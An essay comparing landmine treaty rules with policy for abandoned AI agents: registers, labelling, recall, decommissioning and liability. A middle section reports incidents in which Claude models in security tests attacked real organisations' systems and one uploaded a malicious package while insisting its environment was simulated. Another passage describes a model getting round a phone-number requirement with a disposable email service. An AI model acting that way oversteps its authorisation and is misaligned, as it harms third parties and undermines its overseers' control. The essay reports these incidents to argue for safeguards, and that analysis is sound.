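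Even so, the treaty is only part of the reason countries stopped exporting mines. The United States halted its exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Once more than 160 countries had promised not to buy mines, few customers were left, so an exporter gave up little by stopping. Iran may never have stopped. It claimed to have ended exports in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000, and Iran's defence ministry was still advertising two models in August 2025.

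Production has also fallen. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. The Campaign still lists twelve as producers, none of them members of the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing. Egypt, Israel and Nepal stopped production without joining the treaty. The United States has been on and off the list as its policy changed, and it may return to the list because of the Pentagon memo of December 2025.

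Some of the remaining producers are developing new models. The Indian army received the first of 700,000 new blast mines at the end of 2021, and South Korea plans to mass-produce an artillery-fired mine from 2030. These programs suggest the stigma has little effect on a government that expects to fight on its own border.

The Campaign estimates that non-members held about 160 million anti-personnel mines in 1999 and may hold fewer than 50 million today. But researchers once put China's stock at 110 million, and in 2014 China told them that it had fewer than 5 million. If the 1999 total included the older estimate, this correction alone accounts for nearly all of the apparent fall. It is also unclear whether China counted each scatterable mine or only the containers that hold them.

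The Campaign recorded new mine-laying by Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, four of the 31 governments that were outside the treaty in the period to October 2025. Researchers found no new mine-laying by the other 27, but most of them were not fighting a war in which mines would have been much use. Russia laid mines extensively once it was fighting such a war, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since the count began. American restraint since 1991 could likewise reflect either the stigma against mines or a lack of need for them.

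Votes at the United Nations are an even less reliable sign of commitment to the treaty. Each year the General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting it, and in 2024 the resolution passed 173 to 1, with only Russia against. More than a dozen countries have joined the treaty after years of voting for these resolutions, but all five countries that have now left used to vote for them too. In October 2024 Finland signed a Nordic statement urging every country to join without delay. Less than six months later, its prime minister announced that Finland would leave.

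### Five departures

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025. They argued that the threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for changes in its surroundings. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes the result as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

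In three of the countries the armed forces had earlier said that they could manage without the mines.

| Country | Gave notice | Left | Earlier military view | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No current need to leave (December 2024) | Acquire mines |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Advised against leaving (January 2024) | Acquire mines |
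| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None reported | Produce mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Not a critical capability (2022) | Produce mines |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | None reported | Produce mines |

The Latvian commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, gave the most detailed reasons. He said mines add little to other obstacles, work poorly against mechanised infantry, and need soldiers to watch them day and night in peacetime. He also thought more modern weapons could achieve the same or greater effect.

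These assessments make the departures look more political than military, but they do not prove it. The Estonian commander spoke only of the current situation, and officers may have changed their minds after watching minefields slow attacks in Ukraine. Finland completed a review of the question in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether new evidence persuaded the government. Leaving the treaty may also have helped governments show voters and allies that they take the threat of invasion seriously, even if they never lay a mine.

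Responses to the withdrawals were critical but fairly restrained. The UN secretary-general said he was "gravely concerned", and the president of the Red Cross warned that the consensus against mines was starting to fracture. At least 22 members, about one in eight, publicly expressed concern. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members recorded their "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. Abramson reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

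Critics also warned the departing countries that they could harm themselves. In Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*, Mark Hiznay, who edits the Campaign's research on ban policy, points out that clearing mines can take decades and enormous resources. A country that mines its own border also puts its own people at risk. In peacetime, a well-funded army could keep that risk fairly low with fences and accurate maps. That would be much harder during an invasion, when soldiers are laying mines in a hurry as the front moves.

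ABC News lists none of the five among the governments newly using mines, so leaving has not yet led to any known use. But Polish officials have discussed having about a million landmines for the borders with Belarus and Russia. Finland had kept 15,509 anti-personnel mines for training, more than any other member, and the treaty no longer limits what it does with them.

Three countries have joined in the same period, the first new members since 2017. The Marshall Islands ratified the treaty in March 2025, Tonga joined that June, and Lebanon has joined since. After five departures and three arrivals, the treaty has 162 members, two fewer than at the start of 2025.

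### Why countries leave before a war, and what Ukraine did instead

Any member may leave the Mine Ban Treaty by giving six months' notice and explaining its reasons. If the country is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted the ban to apply in wartime, when an army is most likely to want mines.

The clause also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. Public alarm about Russia's final build-up began only about four months before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A member that waited for a warning like that before giving notice would still be bound when the invasion began, and would then have to stay in the treaty until the war ended. Finland's decision to leave while it faced no immediate threat makes sense under this rule. Without the clause, some of the five might have stayed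 longer, but members could then have left during a war, when their commitment matters most.

Finland has to buy or build mines after it leaves, which takes time and is hard to hide. Under a treaty on autonomous weapons with the same clause, a country that already owned remotely piloted drones might need only a software update to let them choose targets themselves, and could install it on the day its notice expired.

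Ukraine was already at war, so giving notice would not have released it from the treaty. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war with Russia ended. The treaty does not provide for suspension. The government cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases lets a country leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had accepted the mine ban while relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

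The Campaign rejects this argument. Members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", and may not attach reservations when they join. The treaty was also written for events such as invasions, so Ukraine can hardly call this one unforeseen. This last point seems the strongest, because Article 62 generally applies only to changes the parties did not foresee. Ukraine's case is also weaker because it stayed in the treaty for eleven years after Russia broke the promises of 1994 by seizing Crimea in 2014, and did not claim in that time that circumstances had changed.

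The Campaign also cites Article 73 of the same convention to argue that Article 62 does not apply during armed conflict. This argument is less convincing, because Article 73 leaves open any question that arises from the outbreak of hostilities and so does not settle the matter against Ukraine.

Other members have sided with the Campaign. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally, according to Counter-IED Report. That December, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They still count Ukraine as a member and have asked it to keep engaging with them.

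The declaration has had no visible effect on the battlefield. The Campaign's researchers found that Ukraine has been using anti-personnel mines. In its official report of April 2025, Ukraine denied producing any, but volunteer groups had been raising money on social media to make 10,000 for drones to drop. One group wrote that its mines had no self-destruct mechanism. The members have no penalty to impose. If they treat the breach lightly, another country at war may copy it, but if they press Ukraine hard while it is fighting off an invasion, it may give formal notice of withdrawal as soon as the war ends.

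### Can the ban survive a hostile neighbour?

On one reading of these events, the ban works only until a country expects an attack from a neighbour that has not joined. Every European Union country that shares a land border with Russia has left the treaty, and Ukraine has stopped observing it. These members had the most reason to want mines back, which fits sceptics' earlier argument that governments give up only the weapons they hardly need.

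But Norway and Lebanon do not fit the sceptics' view that military need explains membership. Norway also borders Russia and has not left, although its stretch of border is short and remote. Lebanon has fought repeated wars with Israel, a non-member, and chose to join while others were leaving. A sceptic could reply that anti-personnel mines would do little to stop Israeli aircraft, and that Lebanon has more to gain from help with clearance. The Baltic and Finnish assessments are a bigger problem for the sceptics. If those armies were right that they could manage without mines, military need does not explain why their countries stayed in the treaty for so long or why they left.

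On the other reading, the ban still restrains most of the world's governments. In the period to October 2025 the Campaign recorded new use by only one member government, Ukraine, apart from the disputed allegation against Cambodia. Many other members were at peace and had no reason to lay mines, so their restraint is weak evidence that the ban works. The record is more telling in the ten members, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, where governments were fighting armed groups that laid mines. Researchers did not find those governments using mines in return.

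This is evidence of restraint, but it has limits. Mines help a government less against guerrillas than against tanks, because its own patrols have to use the same roads. Reporting from the Sahel is poor. In Mali and the Central African Republic, researchers attributed several casualties to explosive devices laid by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force that fought on the government's side.

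The two readings mostly apply to different countries. The ban seems to hold well among the majority of governments, which face rebels or no enemy at all, and badly among those that fear a land invasion. This weakness is serious but so far limited, since even a million new Polish mines would be less than 2 per cent of the number that members have destroyed.

How limited it remains will depend partly on whether the five countries lay their new mines in peacetime or keep them in depots, and on whether other members near Russia, such as Norway and Romania, stay. Ukraine may be the most important case. If it destroys its remaining 3.4 million mines after the war, as it has promised, governments could see the suspension as a wartime breach of a rule that Ukraine still accepts. If it keeps them, a future government under attack will have a precedent for ignoring the ban without leaving it.

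## Recall, responsibility and clean-up for AI systems left running

The Mine Ban Treaty requires the government that controls mined land to clear it. When somebody leaves an AI system running, several companies or only one person may be able to stop it, and they may not know it is still active. A clean-up rule for such systems therefore has to start by identifying who can stop them.

### Three kinds of long-deployed system

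Some long-deployed systems are agents with standing access, which hold working credentials and act on a schedule or in response to events. One example is the agent that keeps ordering winter coats after the shop's manager has left. The shop, the hosting company, the AI model provider and the supplier that accepts the orders can each stop it. But they may see no reason to, because an abandoned agent whose hosting bill is paid every month looks like any other customer.

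Other systems are models built into products that nobody maintains. Suppose a car park's barrier camera uses a small AI model to read number plates. The manufacturer goes bankrupt, the camera keeps working, and three years later the country adopts a new plate design that the model often misreads. Some drivers get bills for other people's parking. The car park's owner can unplug the camera but cannot retrain the model, and may not know that the camera contains one.

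Downloaded copies of open-weight models are the hardest to trace. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A report led by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

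| | Agents with standing access | Models in unmaintained products | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can still reach it | Its owner, its host, the model provider and the services it uses | The product's owner, and the maker if it still exists and the product is online | Whoever holds the copy |
| Who knows it exists | The person who set it up; the others see only an account | The product's owner, often without knowing about the model | The person who downloaded it |
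| What it can do | Whatever its credentials allow | Whatever the product does | Nothing until somebody runs it, then whatever that person connects it to |

A system can fit more than one column. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba cannot reach those copies, but Airbnb can stop them at any time. The worst combination is probably an agent that runs on a downloaded model, which the developer cannot reach, and on an office computer that its owner has forgotten.

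### How software differs from a buried mine

An operator can stop a hosted agent remotely, unlike a buried mine, and the model provider can change every agent that uses its model with a single update. This makes clean-up far quicker than digging up mines, but one faulty update can also affect all those agents on the same day, whereas a faulty fuze affects only one mine. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for a registry of AI agents, warns that failures could cascade if many agents depend on the same agent.

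Clearance is less effective for AI models than for mines because models can be copied. If deminers find 99 per cent of the mines in a field of 1,000, about 10 remain, and the field is much safer. If investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each of 1,000 copies of a model, about 10 copies also remain on average, but anyone who holds one can make another thousand within hours. The chance of deleting every copy is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Deleting copies can still reduce the number of places where a model is running, but it cannot stop a determined person from using the model.

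Software can also find a way around an obstacle. In its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described a security test in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address. Registering one required a phone number that the model could not pay for, so it found a free, disposable email service instead. A company therefore cannot assume that closing one of an abandoned agent's accounts will stop the agent, because it may do the same job through another.

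Usefulness may matter most for policy. After a war, deminers can remove a mine and almost nobody will need a replacement. Airbnb's copies of Qwen, however, help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and they summarise some 250,000 customer support cases and calls. If Airbnb removed them, it would need another way to do that work. Removing an AI system often means both stopping it and replacing it, and replacing it can take much longer.

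### Two cases from 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals everywhere from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The order did not mention American users, but Khawam explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers.

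Restoring access took nineteen days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back on 26 June for a select group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned for the public on 1 July.

The order shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but may be unable to do so selectively. To cut off only some users, Anthropic would have needed to know who they were. Stopping a model also leaves the rest of an agent in place. An agent built on Fable 5 would have kept its passwords and schedule, and could have carried on if its software switched to another model, such as one of Anthropic's others, which stayed available.

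Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint about process has some support. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, noted that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government had still not published its framework for reviewing new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, calls the result "an emerging system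 of de facto licensing".

The November case concerned models that no single company could withdraw. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, however, those figures refer to earlier Chinese equipment. Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE hardware, years after a committee had warned about it in 2012. The foreword says that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

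Evidence from companies suggests that replacing a model is more likely to take months than years. DoorDash, a food delivery company, estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That estimate did not apply to all of the 25 families of Chinese models it had approved and deployed, on each of which it spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. Replacement across the whole economy could still take years if thousands of companies had to find the models first. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so an investigator could not find such models by following payments. The companies could tell Congress what they were running because their own engineers knew, but a small firm that bought a product containing a renamed model might not know it was there.

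In June the government wrote to one company and the models stopped, but customers who had done nothing wrong lost access too. In November each company could easily have stopped its own copies, but someone first had to find them and work out what would replace them. A recall power therefore suits hosted models, while downloaded models need better records before anything goes wrong.

### When the deployer is wrong about the surroundings

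Anthropic's September report covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each happened during a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. In the prompts, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic had attributed the misconfiguration in an earlier report to a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

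These runs lasted only about 10 to 34 hours, and the people responsible had not moved on. A mine's surroundings change when a war ends, but the surroundings in these runs had not changed. Anthropic's description of them was wrong from the start. The incidents matter here because an abandoned agent can also end up with instructions that don't match its surroundings.

A capable agent might be expected to notice. The evidence is mixed:

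- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for software in the Python language, and 15 systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly called the environment a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.
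- An internal research model stopped its attack once its reasoning concluded that the target was real. In most reruns it continued, so the good outcome may have been luck.
- Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often in reruns that included signs that nobody had authorised the attack.
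- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now also finds biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Both explanations can be true, since Anthropic also believes properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents. The cases support two modest precautions for agents left running. An agent's instructions should state what it is authorised to touch, which none of these prompts did, and the agent should have a working way to give up and hand the task back.

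Anthropic had kept its transcripts and still had difficulty finding the incidents. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and was not discovered until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. A shop that keeps no record of what its agent did could not run such a search.

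### Recording

Amended Protocol II has rules for recording, marking and clearing mines, and some provisions on who should help clear them. Each rule has a plausible AI equivalent, but few of those equivalents are binding yet.

| Rule for mines | AI version | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record where the mines are | A register of agents, their owners and their access | EU registration of high-risk systems postponed; company registers voluntary |
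| Mark mines and minefields | Agents identify themselves to those they deal with | EU duty to tell people in force; identification to other computers voluntary |
| Clear mines before leaving | Shut an agent down or hand it to a named successor | No general duty; EU recall duties for high-risk systems postponed |
| Help with clearance | Liability for the deployer, host or developer | Mostly ordinary contract and negligence law; new EU product rules start on 9 December |

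The protocol's technical annex, in the edition published by the ICRC, requires a minefield record to fix the minefield's location from at least two reference points and to give the number and type of mines, their fuzes, their lifetime, and the date and time of laying. The equivalent record for an AI agent would state where it runs, which accounts it can use, what prompts it to act, when its access ends and when it started. It should also name an owner and state what that person assumed about the agent's surroundings, such as "the shop sells winter coats" or "this machine has no internet connection", so that a colleague can check those assumptions without having to reconstruct them.

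An army must keep copies of its minefield records at a level of command high enough to protect them. The same rule makes sense for companies. If only the shop's manager knows about the coat agent, that knowledge is lost when the manager leaves, just when others need it.

Engineers have already designed registers of this kind. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes one that uses Amazon's AgentCore service. The register lists each new agent as a draft and records its owner, model and tools. Others can use the agent only after it has passed tests and received approval, and it is demoted if its test scores later fall. However, an employee can bypass the register by giving an agent a personal password. Services could prevent this by refusing access to unregistered agents, but each service would have to agree to do so.

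Official standards are less advanced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft proposal from NIST, the US standards institute, for a project on how organisations identify agents and control their access. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the project would build on existing login standards and focus mainly on companies that can see what their agents are doing. This is a reasonable place to begin, but abandoned agents are a problem largely because nobody is monitoring them.

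The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed duties, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Providers will have to register many of these systems in an EU database and monitor their performance throughout their lifetime. Deployers will have to watch how the systems operate and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

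Even then, a system already on the market will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly, although separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. The exemption spares companies the cost of reworking old products, but it favours systems that nobody maintains, since their designs don't change. Protocol V, the CCW's 2003 rules on unexploded and abandoned munitions other than mines, makes a similar compromise. Its main clearance duties don't cover munitions that were already on a member's territory when the protocol took effect there. For those, the protocol just lets the member ask others for help.

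### Marking

Amended Protocol II sets identification requirements that help civilians, investigators and deminers. Signs around a minefield must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border to warn civilians. Each new mine must carry its country of origin, production date and serial or lot number so that investigators can trace it. Anti-personnel mines must also produce a metal detector signal at least as strong as that of 8 grams of iron, so that deminers can find them with ordinary equipment.

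An AI agent likewise deals with both people and machines. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to design any AI system that deals directly with people so that it tells them it is AI, unless this is obvious. A customer who phones a shop and reaches an agent should therefore be told. The coat agent, however, sends its orders to a supplier's server and may never deal with a person. This duty would not help the supplier find out that an AI agent was placing the orders or whom to ask about them.

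A closer equivalent of the 8 grams of iron would be a signed label on each request an agent sends, which the receiving computer could check automatically. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, have been working on signatures for automated web traffic. A label could carry a number for the agent and a contact address. A company department or the host would be the most useful contact, since nobody would answer messages sent to the departed manager.

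Labelling also gives owners a reason to disguise their agents. The Record reported in November 2026 that United Airlines planned to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats. If websites use labels mainly to turn agents away, the owner of the flight-booking agent will want it to pass for a human customer. A labelling rule would work better if websites had to give a reason for refusing a labelled agent, or if labelled agents got a benefit such as a faster connection.

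### Removal after use

The mine rule that transfers best to AI applies when an army leaves an area. If it has laid ordinary anti-personnel mines inside a fenced and guarded area, it must clear them before abandoning the area, unless it hands the area over to another state's forces that accept responsibility for it. A company could apply the same rule whenever an employee leaves or changes jobs, by shutting down each AI agent running in that person's name unless a named colleague accepts responsibility for it.

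The protocol also requires an army that captures a minefield to maintain the protections, as far as feasible, until the mines are gone. A similar rule for AI would make a company that buys another responsible for the agents it acquires, including any missing from the seller's records. The buyer could account for this responsibility when negotiating the price, as it would with polluted land.

Switching off an agent is only part of removing it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes between revoking an agent's current session and removing its identity. An agent that has lost only its session may still be registered and trusted by other systems, which the paper calls "a dormant but persistent threat". It recommends that companies remove an agent much as they would handle an employee's departure. A full removal of the coat agent might go as follows.

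1. Stop the schedule so that the agent places no new orders.
2. Delete its identity and remove it from the access list of every system it used.
3. Cancel the arrangements it has made, including the monthly order with the supplier.
4. Give its records and any unfinished business to a named person.
5. Tell the supplier that the agent no longer acts for the shop.
6. Check the accounts after the next monthly bill to see whether anything is still happening.

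The last step is easy to leave out because the agent appears to be gone once its program stops. An expiry date on its credentials would take care of some of what the shop missed.

No general law in the EU or the United States appears to require a company to decommission an agent it no longer uses. Under the AI Act, a provider that finds its high-risk system does not comply will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but this duty has been postponed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to the car park camera. From December 2027 it will require makers of connected products to fix security flaws for a support period, normally at least five years, and to tell buyers when that period ends. This would not get the camera fixed if its maker had gone bankrupt, or if the problem was misreading a new number plate, which is not a security flaw, but the car park's owner would know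 when to plan for a replacement.

Research on the subject is also at an early stage. AgentHub proposes that a registry show whether an agent is active, deprecated, retired or revoked, with the date and the reason. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs a platform for large numbers of agents, lists a retirement procedure for dormant agents as future work.

### Who should pay

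Under Amended Protocol II, every party is responsible for the mines it uses, but the party in control of an area has to clear it. A party that laid mines in an area it no longer controls must provide technical and material help, as far as the new controller permits. Protocol V, which covers other munitions, adds money to the kinds of help the user owes, but it requires help only "where feasible", which gives a reluctant government plenty of room to refuse.

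The same division would suit many AI agents. The host controls the machines the agent runs on, so it should stop the agent after a credible complaint if the owner does not answer. The deployer put the agent there and should pay for the damage and the clean-up. The developer knows how the model works and should help investigators understand what the agent did. Hosts would not have to monitor everything their customers run. European law already takes a similar approach to illegal content, generally holding hosts liable only if they know about it and fail to act.

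Courts can often hold a deployer liable without any special AI law. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In California, a law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. If the coat agent runs up a bill, the shop is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that nobody told the agent to spend the money.

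Developers will face broader liability in the EU for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A revised directive on product liability treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control. This rule suits hosted models and connected products because it ties liability to the manufacturer's ability to act. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate a business for unwanted goods. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

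None of these rules helps if the deployer no longer exists. Someone else then has to pay, as foreign donors often do for minefields. Suppose 2 per cent of agents end up without an owner, and tracing and removing each costs 150 euros (both figures are invented). A fee of 3 euros on every agent would cover the cost, but careful owners would pay for careless ones. Owners would have a reason to shut agents down properly if they got a deposit back for doing so. But if forfeited deposits had to cover the whole cost, each deposit would have to be 150 euros, which is far too much for a student's experiment. A small fee collected by hosts seems more practical, with deposits only for agents that can spend large sums.

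### Cost, privacy and open research

The most common objection to registers will probably be that they waste time. If recording an agent takes 5 minutes and tracing the owner of an unrecorded one takes 3 hours, a register saves time once more than 1 agent in 36 needs its owner traced. Below that share, the case for a register depends on the harm it prevents. It makes sense to require registration only for agents that can spend money, change records or write to strangers. Software can also fill in most of the record when it issues an agent's credentials.

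Privacy is a more serious objection. A list of somebody's agents might reveal that one books appointments at a cancer clinic and another pays dues to a trade union. A central register of which agents can use which accounts would also be very valuable to thieves. The June recall makes the conflict between privacy and recall worse, because a company could have obeyed the order more precisely if it had known every user's nationality, which many people would not want it to know.

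Mine law suggests a partial answer. Armies keep their own minefield records and do not have to publish them while fighting continues. Afterwards, they must give them to whoever needs them for protection or clearance, though they may delay somewhat for security reasons. A company could similarly keep its own register and disclose the relevant entry after an incident. The label an agent shows to websites could be a number that only its host can link to a person, just as a number plate does not show the driver's name. The host would still hold a lot of information, but most hosts already have their customers' payment details.

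Open research poses a different problem because researchers need to download models, take them apart and run them without asking the developer. A duty to register every copy would burden thousands of harmless users and miss anyone who ignored it. Making developers liable for everything others do with their weights would probably persuade many to stop publishing them. In the United States, such rules might also fail in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

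Most of these difficulties disappear if the duties attach to running an agent with access to other people's systems, rather than to possessing a model. A researcher studying a copy on an isolated computer would then have nothing to register, but the ordinary rules for agents would apply if the researcher gave the model a bank account and a schedule. The House committees' proposals include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would not burden researchers either, and the car park's owner could learn from it which models the camera contains.

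This approach does little about people who mean harm. The House committee reports that users can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such an attacker will not register an agent, label it or shut it down on request. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power could be one. For the most dangerous models, though, the most important decision comes before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can take them back afterwards.
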